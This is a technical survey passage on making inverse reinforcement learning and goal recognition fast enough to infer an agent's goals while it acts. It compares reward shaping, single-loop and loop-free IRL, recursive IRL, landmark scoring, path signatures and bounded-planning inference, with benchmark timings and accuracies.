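Bou and colleagues' method infers what fine-tuning changed, so it can't detect a goal that both models share, because that goal makes no difference to the pairs of replies. The single-step model also fits only tasks that end with one reply. A language model that works through a long task with software tools may take a step only because of what that step makes possible later. To explain the step, an observer has to work out what would follow from it under each reward, which means solving the forward problem again.

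## Can inverse reinforcement learning do without the inner loop?

IRL can do without the inner loop, at least when there is plenty of recorded behaviour to learn from. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that recovers a reward without searching for a policy that suits it, in 26 minutes to two hours per task. Earlier methods kept the loop but reduced the computation in each round. Most of these researchers want to train robots faster from a fixed set of recordings, and much of the saving doesn't help an observer who has just met an agent and seen a few of its actions.

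### Looking less far ahead

How much computation a forward problem takes depends partly on how many steps ahead the program has to plan. In the hall with three doors, a program that plans only three steps ahead from the near wall can't determine whether left is better than right, because every three-step route earns −3. Some IRL methods limit the planning depth anyway, which produces a worse policy in each round.

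Reward shaping can reduce the necessary depth without changing which policy is best. The program assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and replaces the reward with

shaped reward = original reward + γ × (average Φ of the next state) − Φ of the current state

Suppose Φ is minus the number of steps to the left door, and γ is 1 (no discounting). From the starting square, seven steps away, a step left now earns −1 − 6 + 7 = 0, and a step right earns −1 − 8 + 7 = −2. The program can find the best move by looking one step ahead. The potentials of the squares along the way cancel out, so the total reward of every route from the start to the door changes by the same amount, and the shortest route is still the best.

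However, these potentials are the solution to the forward problem. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (Cooke, Klyne and colleagues, 2023) sets each potential halfway between the state's value to an optimal agent and the value of the best first move for an agent that acts at random afterwards. The second value is much easier to estimate, but the experiment took the first from a forward problem that had already been solved.

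They tested the idea on a grid of five squares by five, training a standard reinforcement learning algorithm 500 times for 50,000 steps each. It found the best behaviour sooner with the shaped reward than with the original. With a reward from maximum-entropy IRL, it got stuck in one state and never reached the goal, even though all three rewards have the same optimal policy. Rewards that explain the behaviour equally well can therefore lead to very different amounts of work in the inner loop. (Cooke and colleagues derive their potentials from an upper bound on planning depth that contains a logarithm. With these potentials, the number inside the logarithm is never positive, so the bound no longer applies, and the support for the formula comes from the experiment.)

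Cooke and colleagues call this a proof of concept and say that it doesn't yet make IRL more efficient. A working version would have to estimate the potentials while searching for the reward. It would reduce the computation for each forward problem but not the number of rewards to test. For a newly met agent, the program would start without good potentials, because they depend on the unknown reward.

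### Starting where the expert has been

A program that learns by trial and error also has to discover where the rewards are. Suppose a task takes 20 steps with two possible moves at each, every sequence of moves leads to a different place, and only one of these places has a reward. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, sequences, and nothing along the way shows the learner whether it is getting closer. With 40 steps there are about a trillion. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, use a tree of this kind to prove that standard IRL can need on the order of

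Aᵀ

interactions with the environment, for A actions and T steps, to find a policy even half as good as the best one. The hall is much easier to explore because many routes lead to the same square, and there are only 35 squares.

The recordings reveal where the expert (the observed agent) went, and Swamy and colleagues use this to guide the learner's practice. They place it in states from the recordings. In the example, the learner first starts one step before the end of the expert's route, where it has only two moves to try. Next it starts two steps before the end, tries both moves, and finishes with the move it has already learned. By the time it has worked back to the beginning, it has tried 40 moves instead of up to a million sequences. In general, each round of their method takes at most on the order of

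T³A² / ε²

interactions for an error of ε, multiplied by a logarithmic factor that depends on how many policies and rewards the program considers. Doubling the length of the task multiplies T³ by eight, whereas it squares Aᵀ.

If the reward being tested is wrong, the best route for it may lie somewhere the expert never went, and a learner that practises only around the expert's route could miss it. Swamy and colleagues prove that missing that route doesn't matter for imitation, because the learner only has to do as well as the expert under each reward. (An earlier draft of their paper concluded the opposite.) But it can matter to an observer who wants to know the goal. When an agent ignores a shortcut to a possible goal, as in Baker and colleagues' mazes, that can be evidence against the goal, but the program can use this evidence only if it has found the shortcut.

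The resets can also make mistakes more harmful. The maximum loss guaranteed for standard IRL grows in proportion to the length of the task, while with resets it grows with the square of the length. For an average error of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the maximum is 10 with resets instead of 0.1. The loss can be this large because an early mistake may take the learner to a state that the expert never visited and where the learner has never practised.

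A practical version called FILTER mixes practice from the expert's states with ordinary practice from the start of the task. Swamy and colleagues compared it with an improved version of a standard IRL method on five simulated walking and maze tasks, with 25 recordings for each. FILTER found good policies with much less interaction on four of the five. An even mix worked best for walking, but in the mazes, where exploration is hardest, starting from the expert's states every time worked better.

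Resets require a simulator that can start in any recorded state, which for a robot includes the position and speed of every joint. Most simulators can do this, but a real robot can't be started in the middle of a stride. In 2024, Juntao Ren, Swamy and others removed this requirement with hybrid IRL, which mixes the expert's data into the learner's training instead of using resets.

FILTER reduces the exploration in each forward problem, but the outer loop still tries one reward after another. The resets help most when the recordings cover the whole task. If a newly met agent has taken only three steps, it has shown only the start of its route, and the learner would have to explore the rest without help from the resets.

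### One loop instead of two

The inner loop normally finds the best policy for a reward that the outer loop is about to change. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, avoid much of this work by improving the policy only a little before each change. Each round of their algorithm, ML-IRL, has three steps:

1. Calculate how much reward the current policy can expect after each action, under the current reward function.
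2. Make the actions with higher expected rewards more probable.
3. Compare a recorded run with a run of the new policy, and adjust the reward function to raise the score of the recorded run relative to the other.

The policy is always somewhat out of date, so it could mislead the observer just as an inner loop that stops early could. Zeng and colleagues limit this problem by changing the reward slowly enough for the policy to keep up. They prove that after K rounds, the average gap between the policy and the best one for the current reward is at most proportional to 1/√K. They prove a bound of the same form for the average squared gradient, which measures how far the reward is from a point where small changes no longer improve the fit. Reducing either bound to a tenth therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds.

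This procedure leads to the same answer as maximum-entropy IRL if the reward is a weighted sum of features. With a neural network as the reward, it may settle on a reward that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The proof also assumes that the program can do step 1 exactly, but in their experiments Zeng and colleagues replaced the first two steps with ten episodes of ordinary reinforcement learning.

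They tested ML-IRL on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using one recorded run of each expert. The scores are average total rewards. "Copying" means training a network to predict the expert's action in each state, without using any reward.

| Robot | Copying | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | ML-IRL | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 20 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
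| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

ML-IRL reached between 80% and 98% of the expert's score. It needed about one million steps of practice for Hopper and two million for each of the other robots, compared with 100 million in the earlier example of a full inner loop. But f-IRL, an earlier single-loop method, scored within 10% of ML-IRL on every robot, so the main advance was the proof that such a loop converges.

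ML-IRL reduces the computation for each forward problem by stopping before it is fully solved. One recorded run gave it enough data, but that run was complete. Even if a few actions were enough to identify the goal, a million steps of practice would take about 17 minutes in a simulator running at 1,000 steps per second. The observer would have to repeat most of this practice for the next agent with a different goal.

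### Methods that learn values instead of rewards

Two earlier methods, SQIL and IQ-Learn, avoided the nested loop. SQIL, which Siddharth Reddy and colleagues published in 2020, fixes the reward in advance at 1 for matching the demonstrations and 0 for anything else, then runs reinforcement learning once. This can produce a good imitator, but the reward contains no information about why the expert acted as it did.

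IQ-Learn, published by Divyansh Garg and colleagues in 2021, learns a function Q that estimates the total future reward for each action in each state. Q determines the policy, because actions with higher values are more probable, so the program has no separate policy to train. It also determines a reward:

reward = Q(state, action) − γ × value of the next state

Zeng and colleagues object that this reward is often inaccurate. Q depends on how the environment works as well as on what the agent wants, and the learned Q need not satisfy the equation exactly. In the hall, when a person heading for the left door takes a first step to the left, the value of that step is −7 and the value of the next square is −6, so the reward is −7 + 6 = −1. If the two values are instead estimated as −7.35 and −5.7, each off by 5%, the reward becomes −7.35 + 5.7 = −1.65. An error that hardly affects the policy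 can badly distort the reward. Swamy and colleagues add that it is wasteful to learn how the environment works as part of Q only to subtract it again.

Zeng and colleagues tested this objection by inferring rewards from the behavior of a simulated four-legged robot and using them to train another robot with two disabled legs. A reward that captures the goal should still be useful when the body changes. The second robot scored 320 with the true reward, 188 with the reward from a version of ML-IRL whose reward depends only on the state, and −1 with IQ-Learn's reward, which was therefore useless for this purpose. Chen and colleagues later tested six other tasks, where the inferred rewards' average correlation with the true reward was 0.53 for IQ-Learn and 0.69 for ML-IRL, which also supports the objection.

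An observer might accept this weakness when predicting an agent's next move in the same environment, but has more reason to avoid it when trying to learn the agent's goal, because an inaccurate reward describes the wrong goal.

### Removing the loop

Chen and colleagues avoid training a policy on each guess at the reward. They get their information about the reward from a diffusion policy, a neural network that learns to imitate the expert by correcting noisy actions. During training, the program adds random noise to a recorded action and trains the network to predict the noise. The trained network can then compute the direction in which to change any action to make it more like the expert's.

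This direction also contains information about values. In the maximum-entropy model, if all actions are equally likely before rewards come into it,

log P(action | state) = (Q(state, action) − V(state)) / ε

where V is the value of the state and ε sets how erratic the agent is. V is the same for all actions, so a small change that makes an action more probable must also raise Q. Suppose a person can walk across the hall in any direction and the recordings show them heading straight for the left door. If the program proposes a heading slightly too far to the right, the network's correction points left, so Q must increase to the left. The program learns this without working out how anyone would behave under a guessed reward.

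The method has three stages, and the program goes through each of them once:

1. Fit a function Q whose slopes match the diffusion policy's corrections and which rates the expert's actions above slightly altered ones. Estimate V from it.
2. Adjust the values so that they are comparable between states.
3. Calculate the reward from Q and V with the same equation that IQ-Learn uses.

The second stage is necessary because the slopes show which action is better in a given state but not whether one state is better than another. Adding a different constant to Q in every state would leave all the slopes unchanged. This is the same ambiguity that lets many rewards explain one policy, and the expert's actions can't resolve it. Chen and colleagues choose the constants that keep the implied rewards small and assign zero value to states where the task has ended. When they left this stage out, performance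 fell on all the tasks they tested.

They timed the method against eight others on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The tasks were to steer a point through three mazes, do four jobs in a kitchen with a robot arm, push a T-shaped block into position, and turn a pen with a robot hand.

| Task | Demonstrations | ML-IRL (hours) | Fastest of the eight (hours) | Loop-free method (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
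| Small maze | 2,000 | 9.76 | 1.38 | 0.43 |
| Medium maze | 2,000 | 13.80 | 2.65 | 1.07 |
| Large maze | 2,000 | 13.33 | 3.05 | 1.80 |
| Kitchen | 19 | 18.42 | 3.33 | 1.87 |
| Push a block | 200 | 9.50 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Turn a pen | 200 | 18.52 | 3.79 | 1.71 |

The loop-free method was between 1.7 and 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative, and between 7 and 23 times as fast as ML-IRL. These ratios compare the time each method took to process the same amount of data, so they don't show how long each would need to reach the same quality. The loop-free times include training the diffusion policy. If a trained policy is already available, they fall to between 17 and 91 minutes.

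Some of the time saved comes from working entirely from recorded data, but Chen and colleagues argue that most of it comes from removing the loop. Their comparison with a version of ML-IRL that Zeng and others published in 2023 supports this. That version also works from recorded data but keeps the loop. It took between 2.1 and 6.8 hours, much less than the original ML-IRL but more than three times as long as the loop-free method on every task. Its rewards were also the least accurate of all, with an average correlation of 0.47 with the true reward.

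The loop-free method's average correlation was 0.77, the highest of the nine. But a high correlation doesn't guarantee a useful reward. Chen and colleagues trained new agents on the recovered rewards, and the agents succeeded 98% of the time in the small maze, 39% in the medium one and 31% in the large one, even though the correlation in the large maze was 0.84. An agent in a maze has to choose correctly many times in a row, so a reward that is wrong in only a few places can still lead it into a dead end.

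The results also depend on settings that an observer might not know how to choose. The first stage requires Q to be higher for the expert's actions than for nearby ones by a margin, which Chen and colleagues set to 1. Success in the small maze fell from 98% to 57% with a margin of 0.5, and to 61% with a margin of 2. They could measure success because they knew what the agent was supposed to do, so an observer who doesn't know the goal couldn't test margins this way.

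This method removes the forward problems but still needs a lot of computation up front for each agent. It also replaces some computation with data. Performance fell when Chen and colleagues used half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because Q is reliable only near actions the expert has taken. A few actions from a new agent would cover very little of the environment, and the program would have to retrain its networks before it could infer anything about that agent's reward.

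### Updating after every observation

An observer that receives one action at a time should ideally update its last answer rather than start again. Several earlier IRL methods could do this, but they described the reward with hand-chosen features. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to rewards represented by neural networks. The method is intended for inferring the goals of adversaries. For example, a moving target pursued by a radar tries to infer the radar's objective from the radar's movements during the chase.

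The method, RDIRL, resembles the Kalman filter, which navigation systems use to update an estimated position after each new measurement. In RDIRL, the estimate is the list of the network's parameters, θ, which define a cost (a reward with its sign reversed). After each observation, the program generates some behaviour from its current policy and computes

new θ = old θ − P × (gradient for the observed behaviour − gradient for the generated behaviour)

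Each gradient shows how the cost of that behaviour changes with θ, so the update lowers the cost of what the agent did and raises the cost of what the program predicted. The matrix P sets the size and direction of the step. It accumulates information from all earlier observations, so the program doesn't have to store them.

A smaller inner loop remains. After each update, the program's planner simulates many short sequences of actions and favours those that score best. In CartPole, a simulation in which a cart balances a pole, it simulates 2,000 sequences of 50 steps, or 100,000 steps for each decision. In the radar task it simulates 25 sequences of ten steps, or only 250 steps for each decision.

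RDIRL learned to balance the pole within one episode of 150 observations. Averaged over all episodes, its score was 99% of the expert's, compared with 95% for the best alternative. The difference was larger in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill (68% against 25%), and negligible in Hopper (80.3% against 79.9%). In the radar task, Ghanem and colleagues had the radar pursue the objective each method inferred, then scored it on the true objective. RDIRL averaged 925 and the best alternative 423. The researchers had replaced the other methods' usual learning algorithms with the same planner, so these scores may not reflect how well the original versions work.

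With every method, an episode took about 30 seconds for CartPole and two minutes for a walking robot on an Nvidia H200 processor, so RDIRL is faster because it needs fewer episodes. For CartPole, this is 0.2 seconds per observation. The simulated cart makes 50 decisions a second, so the observer would be ten times too slow to keep up. Real-time inference is much more plausible for the radar, which makes ten decisions a second and needs far fewer simulated steps for each.

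The networks also have to be small. P has a row and a column for every parameter, so its size grows with the square of the number of parameters. The radar's network has about 640 parameters, which gives P about 410,000 entries. A network with a million parameters would give it a trillion entries. Ghanem and colleagues suggest standard approximations for larger networks but have not yet tested them.

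Of these methods, RDIRL comes closest to inferring an agent's goal while the agent is still acting. It doesn't repeat the whole search when new behaviour arrives, and it does most of its computation as each observation comes in rather than at the start. But its network starts with random parameters, and three or four actions would change them only slightly. Outside CartPole, it generally needed several episodes with the same expert.

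When an observer takes part in the task, its own actions also change what the other agent does, which makes goals harder to infer. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that opens doors for a person in a maze and has to work out where the person is going. The algorithm keeps an inner loop, which adjusts the estimate of the person's reward, and an outer loop, which improves the robot's own behaviour. To test each estimate, the program has to work out how both the robot and the person would act, so the forward problem becomes a game between two players. The method reduces one part of the work, the calculation that guides the outer loop, so that it grows with the number of steps in an interaction rather than the square of that number. For 100 steps, that part takes about 100 times less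 computation. But the robot has to collect new interactions in every outer round, so the method suits a person it meets many times with the same destination.

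## Can recognition keep up with an acting agent by planning less?

An observer with a short list of candidate goals can often keep up with an acting agent if it stops calling a planner to compute exact plan costs. It only needs to know which goal fits best, and a rough estimate may be enough. It can save work by testing each goal with less computation, testing fewer goals, or repeating the tests less often as observations arrive. These shortcuts usually reduce accuracy early in the agent's run, when an answer would be most useful to an observer that hopes to help or intervene.

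### Estimating costs instead of planning

A relaxed plan solves a simplified problem in which actions make facts true but never make them false. Suppose the right door of the hall is locked and the key lies in the near left corner, three steps from where the person starts. Walking to the key, picking it up and crossing to the door takes 14 actions. In the relaxed problem, the person still counts as being at the starting point after walking to the key. They can therefore take the seven-step route from the starting point to the door, which brings the total to 11.

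The estimate is too low, but if no action requires a fact to be false, a program can find a relaxed plan in polynomial time, because no action can then block a later one. Ramírez and Geffner used relaxed plans in the fastest version of their 2009 recogniser.

A different shortcut estimates the costs of all the goals together. E-Martín, R-Moreno and Smith developed it in *A Fast Goal Recognition Technique based on Interaction Estimates* because calling a planner twice per goal could take 15 to 30 minutes even on fairly simple problems. Their program builds a plan graph, which lists the facts an agent could make true after one round of actions, after two, and so on, with an estimated cost for each fact.

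Adding up the costs of the facts in a goal can give a badly wrong total. If a trip to the shop for milk costs 10 and a trip for eggs costs 10, a trip for both may cost 11. The program therefore also estimates an interaction for each pair of facts:

interaction(p, q) = cost(p and q) − cost(p) − cost(q)

For the milk and eggs, the interaction is −9. A positive interaction means the two facts interfere with each other, and an infinite one means they can't both be true at that point.

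The program uses this graph to estimate the cost of reaching each goal. It then removes the parts of the graph that conflict with the observed actions and estimates the costs again. It puts the difference between each goal's two estimates into Ramírez and Geffner's formula for the likelihood.

Removing parts of the graph can also remove the true goal, but the program can extend the graph again to restore any goal that is still possible. The cost estimates remain rough. In one of E-Martín and colleagues' examples, the estimated cost of a goal falls from 6 to 5 when the program takes the observations into account, even though the lowest-cost plan has a cost of 6 and already contains the observed actions.

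### Counting landmarks

A test based on landmarks takes even less computation. Landmarks are facts, or combinations of facts, that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) score each goal by how many of its landmarks the agent has reached, which requires no planner calls.

Finding every landmark is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself, so their program looks only for those it can confirm quickly. To check a fact, it removes every action that makes the fact true and tests whether the goal is still reachable in the relaxed problem. If the goal is unreachable even there, every real plan must make that fact true. The program does this once per goal. After each observation, it only compares the action's preconditions and effects with its lists of landmarks. When a landmark is reached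 that must come after certain others, the program marks those as reached too, which helps if it missed some of the agent's actions.

A goal usually consists of several facts, and the score averages the progress towards each:

score = average over the goal's facts of (landmarks reached ÷ landmarks needed)

Suppose block D starts on block B, E starts on A, and R and S are on the table. The agent wants a tower that reads "red", "bed" or "sad" from top to bottom. The observer sees it lift E off A and put E on D. Here is the score for two of the words:

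| Facts in "red" | Landmarks reached | Facts in "sad" | Landmarks reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R has nothing on it | 1 of 1 | S has nothing on it | 1 of 1 |
| R is on E | 1 of 3 | S is on A | 2 of 4 |
| E is on D | 3 of 3 | A is on D | 2 of 4 |
| D is on the table | 1 of 3 | D is on the table | 1 of 3 |
| **Score** | **0.67** | **Score** | **0.58** |

To put E on D, for example, the agent must have an empty hand while E is clear, then hold E while D is clear, then set E down on D. The agent has done all three. "Bed" scores 0.54, so the program correctly ranks "red" first.

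A second version of the score gives less weight to landmarks that several goals share. All three words need D on the table, so this landmark gets a weight of one third. "Red" now scores 0.58, "sad" 0.44 and "bed" 0.42, which widens the lead of "red" from about 0.08 to 0.14.

Neither score ever falls as the agent acts. Putting E on D sets back an agent that wants to spell "sad", because A has to go on D, but the score for "sad" does not fall. Landmarks also don't help in open space. In the empty hall, all routes to a given door share only the starting square and the door itself, so the three doors would tie until the person reached one.

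Pereira and colleagues tested their scores on 15 planning domains, alongside the methods that use relaxed plans, plan graphs and an optimal planner, with a limit of 20 minutes per problem. The table shows their results for Blocks World, with about 20 candidate goals. Each cell lists the average time, how often the returned goals included the true one, and the average number of goals returned.

| Method | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
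| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal planner, two calls per goal | 1,271 s; 41%; 11.4 | 1,284 s; 84%; 7.2 | 1,305 s; 95%; 8.7 |
| Plan graph | 37 s; 66%; 9.1 | 34 s; 81%; 10.7 | 40 s; 100%; 1.2 |
| Relaxed plans | 1.2 s; 87%; 7.8 | 2.5 s; 98%; 2.6 | 6.1 s; 100%; 1.5 |
| Landmarks, top score only | 0.14 s; 40%; 1.1 | 0.18 s; 65%; 1.1 | 0.25 s; 100%; 1.1 |
| Landmarks, within 20 points of the top | 0.15 s; 86%; 8.9 | 0.20 s; 99%; 6.1 | 0.26 s; 100%; 2.5 |

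Judging by the optimal planner's times, most of its runs seem to have reached the limit, so it would probably have been more accurate with unlimited time. The plan-graph program also did worse on these problems than in its developers' tests, and Pereira and colleagues were still trying to find out why.

The landmark times include finding the landmarks, and they stayed below about 0.7 seconds in every domain. An observer following an agent would find the landmarks only once, so its later updates would be faster.

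Faster recognition is less accurate when the observer has seen few actions. After a tenth of the actions, the goal with the top landmark score is the right one only 40% of the time. Returning every goal within 20 points of the top score includes the right one 86% of the time, but leaves nine of the 20 goals. Relaxed plans take about 13 times as long as landmark scoring but do better after half the actions. They narrow the list to 2.6 goals and include the right one 98% of the time, while landmark scoring with a 10-point margin leaves 3.1 goals and includes it 86% of the time.

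Pereira and colleagues found the same weakness in most domains when the observer saw 30% of the actions or fewer, because it had probably missed the landmarks that distinguish the goals. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a maze, has few landmarks per goal to begin with.

They prove that when every action is visible, the true goal always ranks first or ties for first, as long as no candidate goal is part of another. Relaxed plans have no such guarantee. In a domain with cranes and containers, where plans averaged 52 actions, the accuracy of relaxed plans fell from 83% to 68% as the observer saw more of the plan, and their running time rose from 1.6 to 25 seconds.

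### Testing fewer goals

Landmarks can also filter goals. The program discards goals whose landmark counts are well below the best and calls a planner only for the rest. In a domain where a ferry carries cars between ports, filtering cut the optimal planner's time from 1,015 to 46 seconds when every action was visible. Accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, probably because the planner had time to finish. Filtering is riskier when few actions have been observed. With 30% of the actions visible in Blocks World, it halved the relaxed-plan method's time but lowered its accuracy from 87% to 76%, because it sometimes discarded the true goal.

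Vered and Kaminka's method for continuous spaces, such as rooms a robot can cross in any direction, can drop a goal when the agent's movement makes it look implausible and keep an old plan when the latest observation still fits. Tesch and colleagues tested it on maps from the computer game StarCraft, where it made 30 planner calls per problem, compared with 49 for a method that replans for every goal at every observation. It was also slightly more accurate, so the goals it dropped on these maps seem to have been mostly wrong. The 30 calls still took over an hour and a half of computation while the agent was moving.

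With a thousand candidate goals, even the first round of tests takes too long. The Kitchen problems in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* combine 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts into more than 1,000 possible meals. Testing each meal with two planner calls would require over 2,000 calls. The program instead tests only the five meals that its planner selects, using at most ten calls and averaging 23.9 seconds per problem. At the same average time per call, testing every meal would take about 80 minutes.

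| Share of actions seen | True meal among the five selected | True meal ranked first | Single-answer method correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| 40% | 73% | 44% | 33% |
| 60% | 99.8% | 76% | 81% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 92% |

The single-answer method is an earlier recogniser that takes 5.1 seconds and returns the first meal its planner finds. Early on, the program's main problem is its limit of five meals. After a fifth of the actions, the true meal was missing from the selection 78% of the time, so the program could not rank it first in those cases. Later, the selection almost always included the true meal, but the program ranked it first less often than the single-answer method did. The agents in these tests followed optimal plans, which suits a method that looks for an optimal plan to explain the actions.

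In a second domain, Monroe, after a fifth of the actions, the program's top three guesses included the true goal 90% of the time, compared with 65% for the single-answer method. The researchers left out the Monroe problems on which the older method took more than 500 seconds, so these results cover only the easier problems.

### Planning before the agent moves

In the StarCraft tests, the replanning method spent most of its time repeating its calculations while the agent moved. An observer can avoid this by computing likely routes to each goal in advance and comparing the agent's path with them. If the map, the starting point and the candidate goals stay the same, new observations require no planner calls.

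Paths can be hard to compare because they may differ in length, speed and small detours. Tesch and colleagues summarise each path with a path signature, a list of numbers whose length doesn't depend on the path's length. The first few numbers give the total movement in each direction, and the next ones record the order in which the movements happened.

In the hall, suppose one person walks three squares left and then four forward, while another walks four forward and then three left. Both have moved −3 sideways and +4 forward. One second-level number is the sum of each forward movement times the sideways position at the time. It is −3 × 4 = −12 for the first person, who was three squares to the left when walking forward, and 0 for the second. With two dimensions and two levels, the signature has seven numbers, including a constant 1.

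Before the agent moves, the program finds one or more routes to each goal and stores the signature of every partial route in a tree. Routes that begin the same way share a branch, and the program merges points that are nearly the same. After each observation, it computes the signature of the agent's path so far and measures its distance from the matching point on each branch. It gives the highest probability to the goal of the closest branch.

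This assumes the agent moves at the same speed as the stored routes. An optional step, dynamic time warping, stretches or compresses the two paths in time to find the best match between them.

The table shows averages over the StarCraft maps. "Precision" is the share of the returned goals that were correct, averaged over different points in the agent's run.

| Method | Planner calls | Start-up time (s) | Time during the run (s) | Precision |
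| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replan at every observation | 49 | 2,900 | 12,000 | 39% |
| Vered and Kaminka | 30.1 | 2,800 | 5,900 | 42% |
| Stored routes, direct comparison | 7 | 170 | 0.039 | 48% |
| Stored routes, path signatures | 7 | 330 | 0.030 | 51% |
| Path signatures with time warping | 7 | 280 | 20.5 | 54% |

Compared with replanning, storing routes reduced the time during the run from more than three hours to a few hundredths of a second, raised precision, and even shortened the start-up. An earlier method that compares positions directly is about as fast, so most of the speed comes from storing the routes. Signatures improved precision by three percentage points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about nine points between tests. Time warping added another three points but took about 20 seconds, which is too slow for many real-time uses.

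Tesch and colleagues also report accuracies between 84.6% and 86.7% for these five methods. These figures are much higher than the precision, but they appear to count every wrong goal that a method correctly rejected as a success. With seven candidate goals, a method that always returned one wrong goal would still classify five of the seven correctly.

Path signatures work less well for problems described by facts, such as stacking blocks. The program has to turn each state into a long list of zeros and ones, and the distance between two such lists means little. On a set of these problems, the method took 10.1 seconds during the run and 60.6 at start-up, with 52% precision. A recogniser that used only landmarks took 0.57 seconds during the run and 0.13 at start-up, with 45% precision. Replanning took 80 seconds during the run, with 47% precision.

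### Agents that plan only a little way ahead

A person crossing a city rarely works out every turn before leaving home. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) likewise models the agent as planning only a short distance ahead, so the observer doesn't have to plan any further than that to predict what the agent will do.

Their simulated agent searches a limited number of states, sets off towards the most promising one it has found, and plans again when it gets there or when something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random from one search to the next, with an average of 38 states in the main experiments. The search is also slightly erratic. It usually explores the state that looks best, but sometimes picks another:

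P(explore state) ∝ exp(−(cost so far + estimated cost to the goal) / γ)

A small γ makes the search more reliable, and the experiments used γ = 0.1. The randomness is in the planning, so an agent that makes a poor plan will follow it steadily. In Baker and colleagues' model, by contrast, the agent knows the best route but occasionally takes a wrong step.

The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a set of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. It works as follows:

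1. Create several hypotheses for each goal.
2. After each observation, check whether each hypothesis already includes an action for the current moment and state. If it does, keep the plan. If it doesn't, run another short search and extend the plan.
3. Give more weight to hypotheses that predicted what the observer saw.
4. If a few hypotheses hold nearly all the weight, replace the weak ones with copies of the strong ones.

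The probability of a goal is the total weight of its hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis is that the person in the hall is heading for the left door and will take three steps left before planning again. If the person takes those steps, the observer does no planning for this hypothesis until the fourth step. The plans in different hypotheses end at different times, so only a few hypotheses need a new search after any one observation.

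This model can also account for an agent's failures. In Doors, Keys and Gems, an agent moves through a maze in search of one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. In one run, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors. It walks past two keys it will need and uses its only key on the first door, after which no plan can reach the blue gem. At this point, a recogniser that replanned for every goal discarded its earlier inferences and rated all three gems equally likely. SIPS identified the blue gem, because a short search that favours states near the gem could easily produce this mistake.

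Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm's estimates with those of a small group of people who watched ten runs, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. The correlation was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for a version of Bayesian IRL.

### How SIPS compares with Bayesian IRL

The Bayesian IRL in these tests considered a short list of goals instead of a continuum of possible rewards. For each goal, it used value iteration to compute a policy before the agent started, then looked up the probability of each observed action. Several domains were too large to sweep through state by state, so it updated 250,000 randomly chosen states (10,000 in the tiny Taxi domain).

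A second version of Bayesian IRL, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the oracle, was given the test runs in advance and updated only the states that appeared in them. No real observer could do this, but it shows how fast the method would be if the observer knew which states mattered.

SIPS used ten hypotheses per goal, or 30 to 200 in total. In the table, the average time per observation includes a share of the start-up time, and accuracy is how often the true goal ranked first after three quarters of the run.

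| Domain | Method | Start-up (s) | Each observation (s) | Average per observation (s) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi (3 goals, 125 states) | SIPS | 13.0 | 1.80 | 2.55 | 67% |
| | Bayesian IRL | 2.2 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 92% |
| | Oracle | 1.6 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 86% |
| Doors, Keys and Gems (3 goals, about 10⁵ states) | SIPS | 3.3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 74% |
| | Bayesian IRL | 3,326 | 0.12 | 154 | 33% |
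| | Oracle | 150 | 0.12 | 7.01 | 80% |
| Block Words (5 goals, about 10⁵ states) | SIPS | 20.8 | 2.46 | 4.15 | 91% |
| | Bayesian IRL | 687 | 0.27 | 63.6 | 56% |
| | Oracle | 22.2 | 0.05 | 2.12 | 96% |
| Intrusion Detection (20 goals, about 10³⁰ states) | SIPS | 375 | 6.60 | 28.0 | 87% |
| | Bayesian IRL | 18,038 | 0.75 | 1,069 | 5% |
| | Oracle | 98 | 0.02 | 6.00 | 100% |

In Doors, Keys and Gems, SIPS started about a thousand times faster than Bayesian IRL, and in Intrusion Detection about 48 times faster. But in both domains Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing, which is right 33% of the time with three goals and 5% with 20. It still had no useful policy after nearly an hour in one domain and five hours in the other. The comparison therefore shows that value iteration was impractical here, but not how long a successful run would have taken.

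The oracle is a stronger baseline. On average it was slower than SIPS in Doors, Keys and Gems but faster in the other three domains, and it was more accurate late in the run in all four. Much of SIPS's advantage therefore comes from not spending computation on irrelevant states. It finds the relevant ones by searching forward from the agent's current state.

In Taxi, ordinary Bayesian IRL was faster and more accurate late in the run. Taxi has only 125 states, so ordinary Bayesian IRL can solve the whole problem in about two seconds, and there is little to gain from planning less.

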